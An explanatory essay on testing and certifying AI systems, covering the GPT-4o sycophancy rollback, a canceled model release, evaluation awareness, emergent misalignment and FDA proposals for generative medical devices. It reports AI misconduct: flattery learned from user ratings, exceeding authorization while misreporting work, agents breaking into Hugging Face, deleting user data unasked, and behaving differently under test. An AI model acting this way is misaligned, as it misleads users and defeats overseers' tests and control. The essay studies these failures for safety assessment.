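OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Engineers start with a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on examples of ideal replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the weight of each signal helps determine how the finished model behaves.

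The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

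This can happen without anyone choosing to reward flattery. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and two signals each score an honest reply and a flattering one.

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reply | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering reply | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

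The main signal scores the honest reply higher in both cases. But once user ratings count for more than a third of the total, the flattering reply scores higher overall, and training starts to push the model toward it. A small change in the weight given to user ratings can therefore reverse what the model learns.

### What the tests found

OpenAI checked the combined model in four main ways before releasing it:

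| Check | What it involved | Why it didn't stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Standard questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good, and no release test measured sycophancy |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff talking with the model | Some testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy |
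| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Flattery toward ordinary users was largely outside their scope |
| A/B test | A small number of users trying the new version | The users seemed to like it |

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just trained the model to improve. If the model had learned to flatter users, the flattery would have helped it do well in the trial.

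OpenAI then had to choose between good numbers and the vague unease of some expert testers. It released the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". This was harder to see at the time, because experienced testers probably find something slightly off in many updates that turn out fine. But the company could have treated the testers' unease as a reason to work out what was wrong and measure it.

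OpenAI could also have anticipated this behavior. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But the company had no acceptance criterion for sycophancy.

Such a criterion wouldn't have been hard to write. For example, testers could have asked each version of the model to grade 500 essays twice, once saying that the user wrote the essay and once saying that a stranger did. Suppose the old version scored essays 4 points higher out of 100 when told the user wrote them, and the new version scored them 15 points higher. A rule that this gap could grow by at most 2 points would have blocked the release.

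### The rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was far quicker than the withdrawal of rofecoxib, which took more than five years. Software makers can often restore an old version almost immediately if they have kept it. But according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and restoring the old model couldn't undo any decisions they had already made on the update's advice.

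OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be fairly subtle. It was wrong, even though it had the training data, the test results and several experts' impressions, and it concluded that there is no such thing as a "small" launch. Rules that exempt minor changes from a new assessment rely on the developer to recognize which changes are minor.

### A release that OpenAI canceled

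When OpenAI tested the April update, it used its deception evaluations mainly to track progress, not usually to block a release. After the rollback, it promised that problems with deception, reliability or personality could stop a launch, even if the evidence was hard to quantify and the A/B tests looked good.

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some ways, including "laziness", but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Jain also mentioned how the model reported its work to users. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety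 Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on both points.

These two faults are worse together. If an AI agent exceeds its instructions but reports this accurately, the user can reverse what it did. If its reports are unreliable as well, the user has to inspect the work to find out. The improvement in laziness may also be connected, since a model that gives up less easily might be more willing to go beyond its task. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, notes that the model didn't check back for further directions.

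The main difference from April 2025 is that OpenAI had named these behaviors and tested for them, and a bad result was enough to stop the release. But OpenAI also set the bar, ran the tests and made the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives the company credit but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product. Jain called the bar "extremely high" without giving a figure. A certifier would want the figure in writing before the test, for the same reason the sepsis researchers fixed their thresholds in advance.

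A failed test is also easier to interpret than a passed one. GPT-6.1 Astra's results were good evidence of two particular faults, but better results on the same tests would have revealed little about faults that nobody tested for. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper accepts that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because complex new behavior emerges at each level of capability.

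### Rare behavior and behavior nobody has named

Some behavior is hard to describe because it may never occur in a trial, like a drug's rarest side effects. If a chatbot encourages self-harm in one of every million conversations, a trial of 100,000 conversations would probably find no cases, but at 500 million conversations a week there would be about 500 cases every week.

Some questions are also far more likely than others to produce a harmful reply. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues found that the riskiest question in a large set is predictably riskier than the riskiest one in a small set. A small trial therefore tends to miss the questions that will produce most of the harmful replies.

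Other behaviors go undescribed because no tester has thought of them. Someone has to decide what counts as failure before a test can check for it, so developers often discover these problems only in use. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method OpenAI developed to find them. AI models search past conversations for signs that a user was becoming more upset or discouraged, then judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. Conversations with such signs were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

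In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, but the request was unclear about whether to delete particular cells or entire rows. The assistant supplied code that deleted entire rows, without asking or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. In another case, the assistant repeatedly promised to work on something in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours.

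The method can find problems without a list of what to look for, and Sheahan found that more capable models were better at it. But the method starts from users whose mood got worse. Flattery often improves people's mood, so the method might have missed many of the conversations that made the April 2025 update harmful. It also works only after release, when a certifier has already decided.

### Long conversations and groups of agents

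Testers can check one reply fairly easily, but the number of possible conversations grows quickly with length. If a user could respond in only 10 ways at each turn, there would be 10^20 versions of a 20-turn conversation. The tester also has to imitate a user who reacts to what the model writes.

A pattern may be visible only across several replies. Sheahan describes an assistant that, over eight consecutive turns, ended almost every message with the same offer to continue instead of taking the obvious next step. Each offer was harmless on its own and the repetition was only annoying, but persuasion can build up in the same way. In its first account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

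Long tasks cause a similar problem for agents. OpenAI's Dean Ball, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, wrote that new risks can emerge as models work for longer, and that the company had observed problems while using an unreleased model internally. An agent that works for a day makes many more decisions than one that works for ten minutes, and an early mistake can affect every later decision.

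Groups of agents interact in ways that tests of individual agents don't cover. A group of 1,000 agents has almost 500,000 possible pairs, before counting larger subgroups. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had built their own message board. A tester who examined one agent alone might never see this, because it would have no other agents to message. A description of a group's behavior would need to specify how many agents there are, what they can share and what each one is trying to do.

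### Narrow retraining and new tools

Retraining a model for one purpose can change how it behaves elsewhere. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Some of the retrained model's answers said that AI should enslave humans.

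The researchers also trained a model on data in which users gave a legitimate reason for wanting insecure code, such as a class on computer security. That model learned to write the same kind of code but didn't become hostile. This suggests that the effect depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. A developer who looked only at the code would have had trouble predicting the difference.

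A change plan therefore has to cover more than testing what the retraining was supposed to change. A maker that retrains a hospital assistant on billing codes also has to check its medical advice. Betley and colleagues used deliberately bad examples, so a maker with good data has less reason to expect such a dramatic result. However, the April 2025 update had side effects even though OpenAI meant all of its changes as improvements.

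New tools can change what a model can do without any retraining. A model that can only write text might suggest a possible security flaw in a program but could not check it. If someone lets it run code, it can test the idea, discard it and try hundreds more. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) says that, "with the right tools and access", the model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

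An assessment of such a model therefore applies to a particular set of tools. A certificate could list those tools and require another assessment when someone adds a new one. That is practical for a hospital product, where one company controls the setup, but much harder for a model that thousands of other companies connect to their own software.

### When a model recognizes a test

Test results are good evidence about later use only if the system behaves similarly in tests and in use. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested, such as an unrealistic scenario or a question from a well-known collection, and respond differently.

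OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) treats this as a limit on its own evidence. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable across settings. The test results are best considered together with the findings on evaluation awareness, OpenAI's term for a model recognizing that it is being tested. OpenAI also looks for "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded.

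Running more tests doesn't correct for a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 3% of the time otherwise. A million recognizable tests would estimate the 1% rate very precisely, but ordinary users would still get unsafe answers 3% of the time. Developers can make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations, and can compare the results with the model's behavior in use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes combining alignment tests with close monitoring while staff use a model internally, then adding further safeguards after release.

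More generally, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) shows that finite testing alone cannot rule out that a system will act differently once certified.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes argue that mathematics makes it impossible to verify AI systems, citing a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, such as whether a program ever prints a certain sentence. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property.

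Suppose someone claims to have a procedure that can tell, for any program, whether it will ever print "Stop taking your medicine".

1. Choose any other program, P, and an input for it.
2. Write a new program that runs P on that input with its output hidden, and prints the sentence if P finishes.
3. The new program prints the sentence only if P finishes, so the procedure can be used to find out whether P finishes.
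4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the claimed procedure can't exist.

But a certifier only needs an answer about the program in front of it, not a procedure that works for every program, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. An inspector can check the chatbot that only returns entries from a clinic's list by reading the list. A certifier can also refuse any system whose safety the maker can't prove. It will reject some safe systems, but it never has to solve the general problem, which is impossible.

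The theorem also assumes programs that may run forever with unlimited memory. A locked model that accepts messages of limited length and writes replies of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could check them all, but in practice there are far too many. If messages can contain up to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 10^5,000 possible messages, compared with 10^130 combinations for the lock in the *Amgen* case.

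But exact proofs don't always require trying every input. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) describe an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance system made of neural networks with about 300 neurons each. Researchers used software to prove that a network met exact safety conditions for every input in a stated range. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is guaranteed to be fast for every network. According to Levy and Perl, these methods become impractical above a few thousand neurons and require access to the network's weights.

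Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to write the safety condition exactly. This is possible for collision avoidance, where the inputs are quantities such as distance and speed. "Never gives dangerous medical advice" describes replies by what they do, as Amgen's claims described antibodies. Nobody has a formula that sorts replies into dangerous and safe, and for chatbots the lack of one may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network.

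### How many trials a small difference needs

If proof isn't practical, a certifier can estimate how often a behavior occurs by testing a sample. The number of tests needed depends heavily on how small a difference the certifier wants to rule out. Singh gives an example from a simulation of cooperating robots controlled by AI models. In 18 of 40 trial runs (45%), the models sent commands that would have brought the robots closer together than a set minimum distance.

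Suppose a certifier wants to rule out a rise of one percentage point, from 45% to 46%. The test should approve a system whose true rate is 45% at least 95% of the time, and approve one whose rate is 46% no more than 0.625% of the time. Singh calculates that any such test needs about 22,942 trials on average. The minimum is

*N* ≥ *d*(0.95, 0.00625) / *d*(0.45, 0.46)

where *d*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) measures how easily data can distinguish one probability from another. The top of the fraction is about 4.62 and depends on how reliable the test has to be. The bottom is only about 0.0002, because rates of 45% and 46% produce very similar results. Other differences give the following minimums:

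| Rise to exclude from a 45% base rate | Minimum average number of trials |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 230 |
| 5 points | 923 |
| 2 points | 5,747 |
| 1 point | 22,942 |
| 0.5 points | About 91,700 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many trials, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 40 trials, the typical error in a measured rate of 45% is about 8 points, so a one-point rise is undetectable. With 22,942 trials, the error is about a third of a point.

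Ruling out a drop in the intensive care alarm's sensitivity from 90% to 88% with the same reliability would take data from about 2,300 emergencies. A ward with three emergencies a day would need more than two years to collect that much.

Detecting even a large change in the rate of a rare event takes many trials. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, ruling out a doubling of that rate would take about 150,000 conversations. A computer can run and grade some kinds of trials overnight, but others need a doctor to read each reply.

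The trials must also be independent. Singh points out that words or video frames from the same episode don't count as extra trials, so a conversation with 100 replies is closer to one trial than to 100. A certifier that wants the same assurance for each of 20 languages would need about 20 times as many trials, and slightly more because it would have 20 chances to approve something by mistake.

None of this excuses the GPT-4o update. Its flattery was common enough for the company to recognize it within two days, so a few hundred well-chosen questions would probably have revealed it. Sample size matters most when testers have already decided what to measure and are looking for a small difference or a rare event.

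### The case for statistical certification

Levy and Perl think regulators should accept these limits and certify systems statistically. They argue that the EU's AI Act and the main US risk framework require safety without giving a number for acceptable risk. In aviation, by contrast, a critical function such as flight control may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing per hour.

Under this proposal, a public authority first decides the acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs it covers. A statistical test then estimates an upper limit on the system's failure rate. This separates how much risk people should accept from how much a system has, two questions that regulators often mix up. The test gives a clear pass or fail and needs no access to the model's internals. An outsider can confirm or overturn the certificate by repeating the test against the same criteria.

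Levy and Perl demonstrate this on an automatic braking system, using an existing method called RoMA. RoMA takes an input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer. It then fits a bell curve to these scores and calculates how likely a score is to exceed a chosen threshold. A related method, gRoMA, repeats this for many randomly chosen inputs and combines the results.

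RoMA can estimate very low failure rates because it measures how close the network came to an error, even when no error occurred. Suppose the network's confidence in wrong answers averages 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a failure occurs when that confidence exceeds 0.50. This threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so if the confidence values follow a bell curve, the chance of failure is about one in a billion. If the maker only counted failures, it would need about three billion trials without one to support the same claim.

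However, the result depends on the bell curve being accurate far beyond any score the testers observed. RoMA checks whether the scores fit the curve, but a few thousand samples provide no direct evidence about events that happen once in a billion. In tests on the small collision-avoidance networks, its estimates differed from the exact probabilities by less than 1%. That is encouraging, but the networks were tiny compared with a chatbot, and if 1% means one percentage point, an error that size would far exceed a limit of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the scores don't always follow a bell curve, for example when language models are tested with typing errors. The method also excludes deliberate attacks.

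Language models are also hard to certify because small changes in wording can greatly change their behavior. Levy and Perl cite research in which leading models switched between refusing and carrying out harmful requests 5–20% of the time after minor changes in phrasing. A certificate for one set of phrasings might therefore be a poor guide to how a model responds to another.

### Forecasting rare behavior from smaller samples

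Jones, Tong and colleagues also use near misses, but apply them to language models. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model will give a particular harmful reply, even if it never gives it. They can calculate this probability for an exact piece of text from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive token, but for broader kinds of behavior they have to sample many replies to the same question.

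They then look at how the highest of these probabilities rises as they add questions. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the idea:

| Number of questions | Highest probability of the harmful reply |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 10 |

A developer that tested 10,000 questions would probably see no harmful replies. But the trend suggests that among 10 million questions, at least one will produce the harmful reply about a tenth of the time. The researchers' actual method fits the curve more carefully. They tested it on behaviors such as giving instructions for dangerous chemicals, and found that it could forecast risks for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had used to make the forecast.

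This improves on counting failures, and a certifier could use it to decide whether a product is ready for a much larger release. It makes rare behavior easier to describe in advance, provided the test questions resemble the ones users will ask and the trend continues.

Researchers also have to name a behavior before they can forecast it, so OpenAI could not have used the method to foresee the flattery unless someone had chosen to measure it. Each forecast applies to only one version of a model, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in its first year.

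## Generative medical devices: a US proposal to test competence

OpenAI could release the GPT-4o update without asking a regulator, but a company that sells a chatbot to diagnose or treat patients in the United States generally needs FDA authorization. The FDA is still working out how to judge these products. On August 18, 2026, it released *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change FDA policy. The FDA also left open whether current law allows it to do what the paper describes.

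It is unclear whether FDA has authorized a generative device yet. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that it had not. But the consultancy Innolitics, in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), points to UpDoc's software, which FDA cleared in December 2025. Innolitics says the software uses a language model to talk to the patient, with a fixed protocol underneath. The disagreement may be about whether such a product counts as generative.

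### Examining a device like a doctor

Fibresolve takes a CT scan and returns one of two answers. A generative device might accept anything a patient types and reply in any words, so its maker can't test every case. FDA reasons that nobody tests doctors on every case either. Doctors take exams, practice under supervision and face further checks during their careers. FDA is considering a similar sequence for devices, starting with "benchmarking", or large numbers of tests without patients. The maker would then confirm the results in clinical or realistic conditions, and monitoring would continue after release.

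The maker would have to test the finished product. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that prompts, safeguards and the user interface can all affect performance, so good results for the underlying model alone are unlikely to be enough.

### The risk grid

How much evidence FDA expects could depend on where a function falls on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. From least to most independent, a function might give information that doesn't direct the user (such as a heart disease risk score), give information that directs an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act fully autonomously.

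Advice to use hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is near the low-risk end, and software that orders clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke on its own is near the high-risk end. Autonomy alone doesn't determine the risk. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives FDA's example of software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat, which is less risky than the stroke software.

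Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't move it down the grid. FDA may place a function higher if patients use it, because they are less able to spot mistakes. It would also consider whole conversations, since a chatbot that starts by explaining what ibuprofen does might end by telling someone to take it.

### Ten kinds of test

Innolitics lists ten elements that FDA might include in benchmarking. A maker would need only those relevant to its device's use and risk.

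| Group | Element | What testers might check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Emergencies | Whether the device sends people to hospital too late, or when they don't need to go |
| Safety | Scope | Whether users can push it outside its role, and whether it refuses proper questions |
| Safety | Uncertainty | Whether it is overconfident or fails to defer to a clinician |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and special groups of patients |
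| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Whether it asks follow-up questions before settling on an explanation |
| Clinical proficiency | Calculation | Doses by weight or kidney function, and unit conversions |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Whether patients understand it, and whether it encourages too much trust |
| Generalizability | Reliability | Repeated questions, rewording and long conversations |
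| Generalizability | Subgroups | Performance across dialects, accents and levels of literacy |
| Agentic | Taking actions | Whether it notices tool errors and stops for human approval before irreversible steps |

The emergency test checks whether the system resists over-reassuring users, which would cover some of the harm a flattering chatbot can do. But the list of tested behaviors still includes only those that someone has already identified.

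Public tests have other weaknesses. A model may have seen the questions in training, strong models may all score close to 100%, and the questions may not resemble real patients' messages. FDA asks whether independent organizations could help by keeping secret test sets.

FDA would want the people who grade the answers to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer, and would apply the same rule to an AI grader. Innolitics suggests that doctors could grade 1,000 reports out of 10,000, and their grades could be used to train a model that grades the rest. This would save a lot of work, but it is risky when errors are rare. If one report in 1,000 contains a dangerous mistake, the doctors would see only about one such report, far too few to measure how often the AI grader misses these mistakes.

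### From old records to new patients

For clinical confirmation, FDA describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigor and exposure of patients:

1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment runs it alongside normal care, with its outputs hidden from the people providing the care.
3. Standardized patient interactions use trained actors who play patients.
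4. Clinician adjudication has clinicians judge how the device handled real cases.
5. A prospective study follows patients as they use the device, sometimes in a randomized trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. Shadow deployment, which uses current cases without putting patients at risk, would suit software that drafts X-ray reports. It works less well for a chatbot, because a patient who never sees the first reply can't respond to it. Actors can carry on a conversation, but they can play only a limited number of patients.

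There may also be no single right answer to compare the device's output with. FDA suggests comparing it with the consensus of a panel of clinicians that reflects the standard of care, or with a "median clinician in practice". Another possible comparison is with the care patients would get without the device, which might be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all. A chatbot that does worse than a good doctor could still help someone who can't see one, but it could also discourage people who can see a doctor from doing so.

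### Less evidence before approval, more after

The FDA asks whether it should sometimes accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after release. For monitoring, it suggests repeating the benchmarks on a schedule and after important changes, having independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and checking for drift.

Innolitics strongly favors this trade and has argued for it since 2024. It points out that a study before release covers one version and one group of patients, often months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Studies can also bankrupt a small company before it sells anything. Innolitics has a commercial interest because it helps companies get such devices authorized, but its point about unpredicted failures is good.

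The drawback is that patients encounter some of the failures first. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one of every 200 conversations. A test of 3,000 conversations would almost certainly include at least one case, but a test of 300 would include none about 22% of the time. If the maker ran only the smaller test and released the chatbot into 50,000 conversations a month, patients would receive about 250 dangerous replies in the first month. Clinicians who reviewed 1,000 random conversations would see about five of these replies and would probably discover the problem, but only after most of those patients had read the advice.

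A slower release would be much safer. If the maker allowed only 2,000 conversations in the first month and clinicians reviewed half, they would still see about five dangerous replies, but patients would receive about 10 instead of 250. Neither plan would help much with harm that builds up over months or that reviewers can't recognize from a transcript.

The trade also depends on companies doing the monitoring, and drug companies have often failed to finish the studies they promised after approval. MedTech Dive reported that the device industry group AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA consultation, opposed universal monitoring requirements and said that duplicating existing rules could harm safety and innovation. If companies accepted the lighter testing but resisted the monitoring, patients would be worse off than under the current rules.

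In *Regulating a Moving Target*, on the FDA Law Blog, Lenz (2026) notes that existing FDA guidance already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence for a device. In her experience, the agency has been reluctant to use that option. However, FDA's TEMPO pilot now exempts some digital health products from premarket authorization requirements while their makers collect real-world data. According to MedTech Dive, one participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy by phone through an AI voice agent.

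### When the supplier changes the model

A company that builds a device on another firm's model may not know how that model was trained or when it will change. FDA proposes to address this with a voluntary "master file", in which the model's developer would give FDA confidential details. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares this to a company that makes gel capsules and tells FDA what is in them without telling the drug companies that use them.

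The file could cover the model's design, the origins of its training data, its known failures in healthcare and commitments to give notice of updates. According to Innolitics, the file would not authorize the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to provide evidence for its own device.

FDA recognizes that developers have "limited incentive to disclose" this information. Medical devices may be a small part of a large AI company's business, and a file that revealed weaknesses could cause problems for the rest of the business. Innolitics thinks some developers might submit one anyway to attract medical customers. This seems most likely if device makers start refusing to buy models without a file.

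A master file wouldn't stop a supplier from updating its model. FDA asks separately how device makers should detect and respond to a supplier's changes, and whether they should only document a change or wait for the agency's authorization. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency has contracts and technical controls in mind. For instance, a chatbot's maker could require its supplier to give 90 days' notice and keep the old version available during that time. The maker could then repeat its tests on the new model before any patient used it.

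Without such a contract, the maker could run the same test questions every night, as Innolitics proposed to FDA in 2024. This might catch a large change by the next morning, after up to a day of use, but it would be less reliable for small changes or rare mistakes. A change plan authorized in advance could specify how to respond, but if the supplier had already withdrawn the old model, the maker's only option may be to switch the device off.

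### Where the comparison with doctors fails

In answer to *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, the American Medical Association says that AI cannot be. FDA isn't proposing to license software as a doctor, but its approach relies on some of the reasons people trust a medical license, and not all of those reasons apply to software.

A medical exam can be fairly short because examiners already know a lot about the candidates, who are all human and have spent years in medical school and on hospital wards. If a candidate can adjust a dose for kidney disease, an examiner can reasonably assume that she will still do it when the patient misspells the drug's name. That assumption is much weaker for a language model, because small changes in wording can reverse its answer. FDA's reliability tests address this directly, but they require a model to answer far more questions than a doctor to support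 the same conclusion.

Doctors also have personal reasons to be careful, since they can lose their license or be sued. Neither can happen to a model, so any penalty has to fall on a company or a clinician. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals asked FDA to hold developers responsible because developers are best placed to evaluate their products. Being held responsible could give developers a similar reason to be careful.

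The assumption about slow change fails most clearly. A doctor's knowledge and habits change over years, so an exam she passed in January is still good evidence in June, and a doctor who replaced her would need her own license. But a supplier can replace a model overnight without changing the product's name, and the new model may have different strengths and faults.

Repeating the benchmarks would be like giving the new doctor an exam. Benchmarks might take a night to run, while a study with patients can take months. If a supplier replaces the model every three months, the device maker may have benchmark results for each version but clinical evidence only for an old one. The certificate would then depend more and more on benchmarks and less on clinical evidence, the equivalent of supervised practice.

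In other ways, software is easier to examine than a doctor. A tester can ask a model the same question 1,000 times, or give every new version the full exam, which no doctor would tolerate. Because copies of a model are identical, evidence from one hospital is also more useful at another, as long as the patients and settings are similar. But every copy also has the same faults, so a mistake about a drug that would endanger one doctor's patients could endanger patients at every hospital that uses the model.

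### Objections and the next steps

Lenz mainly objects that FDA never discusses how makers should set the requirements that determine acceptance criteria. For an infusion pump, a maker might first decide that the dose must be within 5% of the setting, and the pass mark follows from that. For a chatbot, a maker can't tell from "recognizes emergencies" whether to set the pass mark at 90% or 99%. Someone first has to decide which emergencies count, how many missed cases are acceptable and whether anyone else would catch them. Lenz thinks how to set requirements should be discussed before risk and testing.

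Comparing the device with clinicians only partly answers her, because clinicians can be an easy standard, as the experts were for Fibresolve's sensitivity. A maker still has to explain why matching a particular group of clinicians would be good enough.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the general idea of the grid but objected to testing for "competency", a term it thinks could imply humanlike ability. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asked for tests of specific tasks instead. The two approaches may differ less than they seem to, because FDA already wants to choose tests based on the device's intended use.

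The Chamber's concern about sharp boundaries is more serious. Suppose "see a doctor today" required a clinical study and "consider seeing a doctor" did not. A company might choose the vaguer wording to avoid the study, even though a patient with chest pain needs the clearer one. The Chamber wants objective criteria for placing a device on the grid and requirements that rise gradually with risk. Covington points out that FDA hasn't said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to its three existing classes of device.

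Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some experts question FDA's legal authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. States, not FDA, license doctors in the US. The general chatbots that many people ask about their health are currently outside FDA's oversight. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she considers asking them about health one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in the field. A company could therefore face strict tests for a medical chatbot while patients ask a general one the same questions.

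The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that FDA was still planning its policy in early November.

Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The first generative devices may set the standard before then. FDA has acted ahead of legislation before, authorizing some change plans as early as 2020, about two years before Congress gave them a legal basis.

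## A worked specification for one adaptive system

A maker can write a good advance description without waiting for new rules, because it can take most of the parts from the earlier cases. In the illustrative specification below, the sepsis alarm, its maker and the 12 hospitals are imaginary, as are any figures without a named source.

Each hospital admits 20,000 adults a year, and about 2% of them, or 400, develop sepsis. Every 15 minutes the software gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100, and it sounds an alarm if the score reaches that hospital's own threshold. The maker retrains the model every quarter and sends all the hospitals the same version.

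Epic Systems, a US company that sells health record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2021, covers 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

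Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but at Michigan it was 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Intended use and exclusions

The first entries borrow from drug labels:

- **Use:** The alarm warns nurses and doctors that a patient may have sepsis or develop it within 24 hours. They must examine the patient before starting treatment.
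- **Setting:** Emergency departments, general wards, surgical wards, cancer wards and intensive care units at the 12 hospitals.
- **Exclusions:** Children, maternity patients, anyone who had surgery in the last 90 minutes, and trauma patients who are not yet stable.
- **A caught case:** The alarm sounds within 24 hours of the onset of sepsis and before anyone orders antibiotics.

The exclusions come from a continuous sepsis monitor that the FDA cleared in April 2026. Its maker, Bayesian Health, had not validated it for these patients.

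The last entry is there because of Epic's model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by recognizing cases that doctors have already recognized. For the imaginary alarm, two doctors read the patient's record and decide whether sepsis occurred and when it began. If a doctor ordered antibiotics before the alarm sounded, the case counts as a miss. This lowers the alarm's score in hospitals where doctors act quickly, but the alarm is also less useful there.

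### Performance claims by patient group

As Amgen's patents showed, a broad claim needs support across its whole range. The maker therefore makes separate claims for different kinds of ward:

| Measure | Claim |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity for all covered patients | Above 80% |
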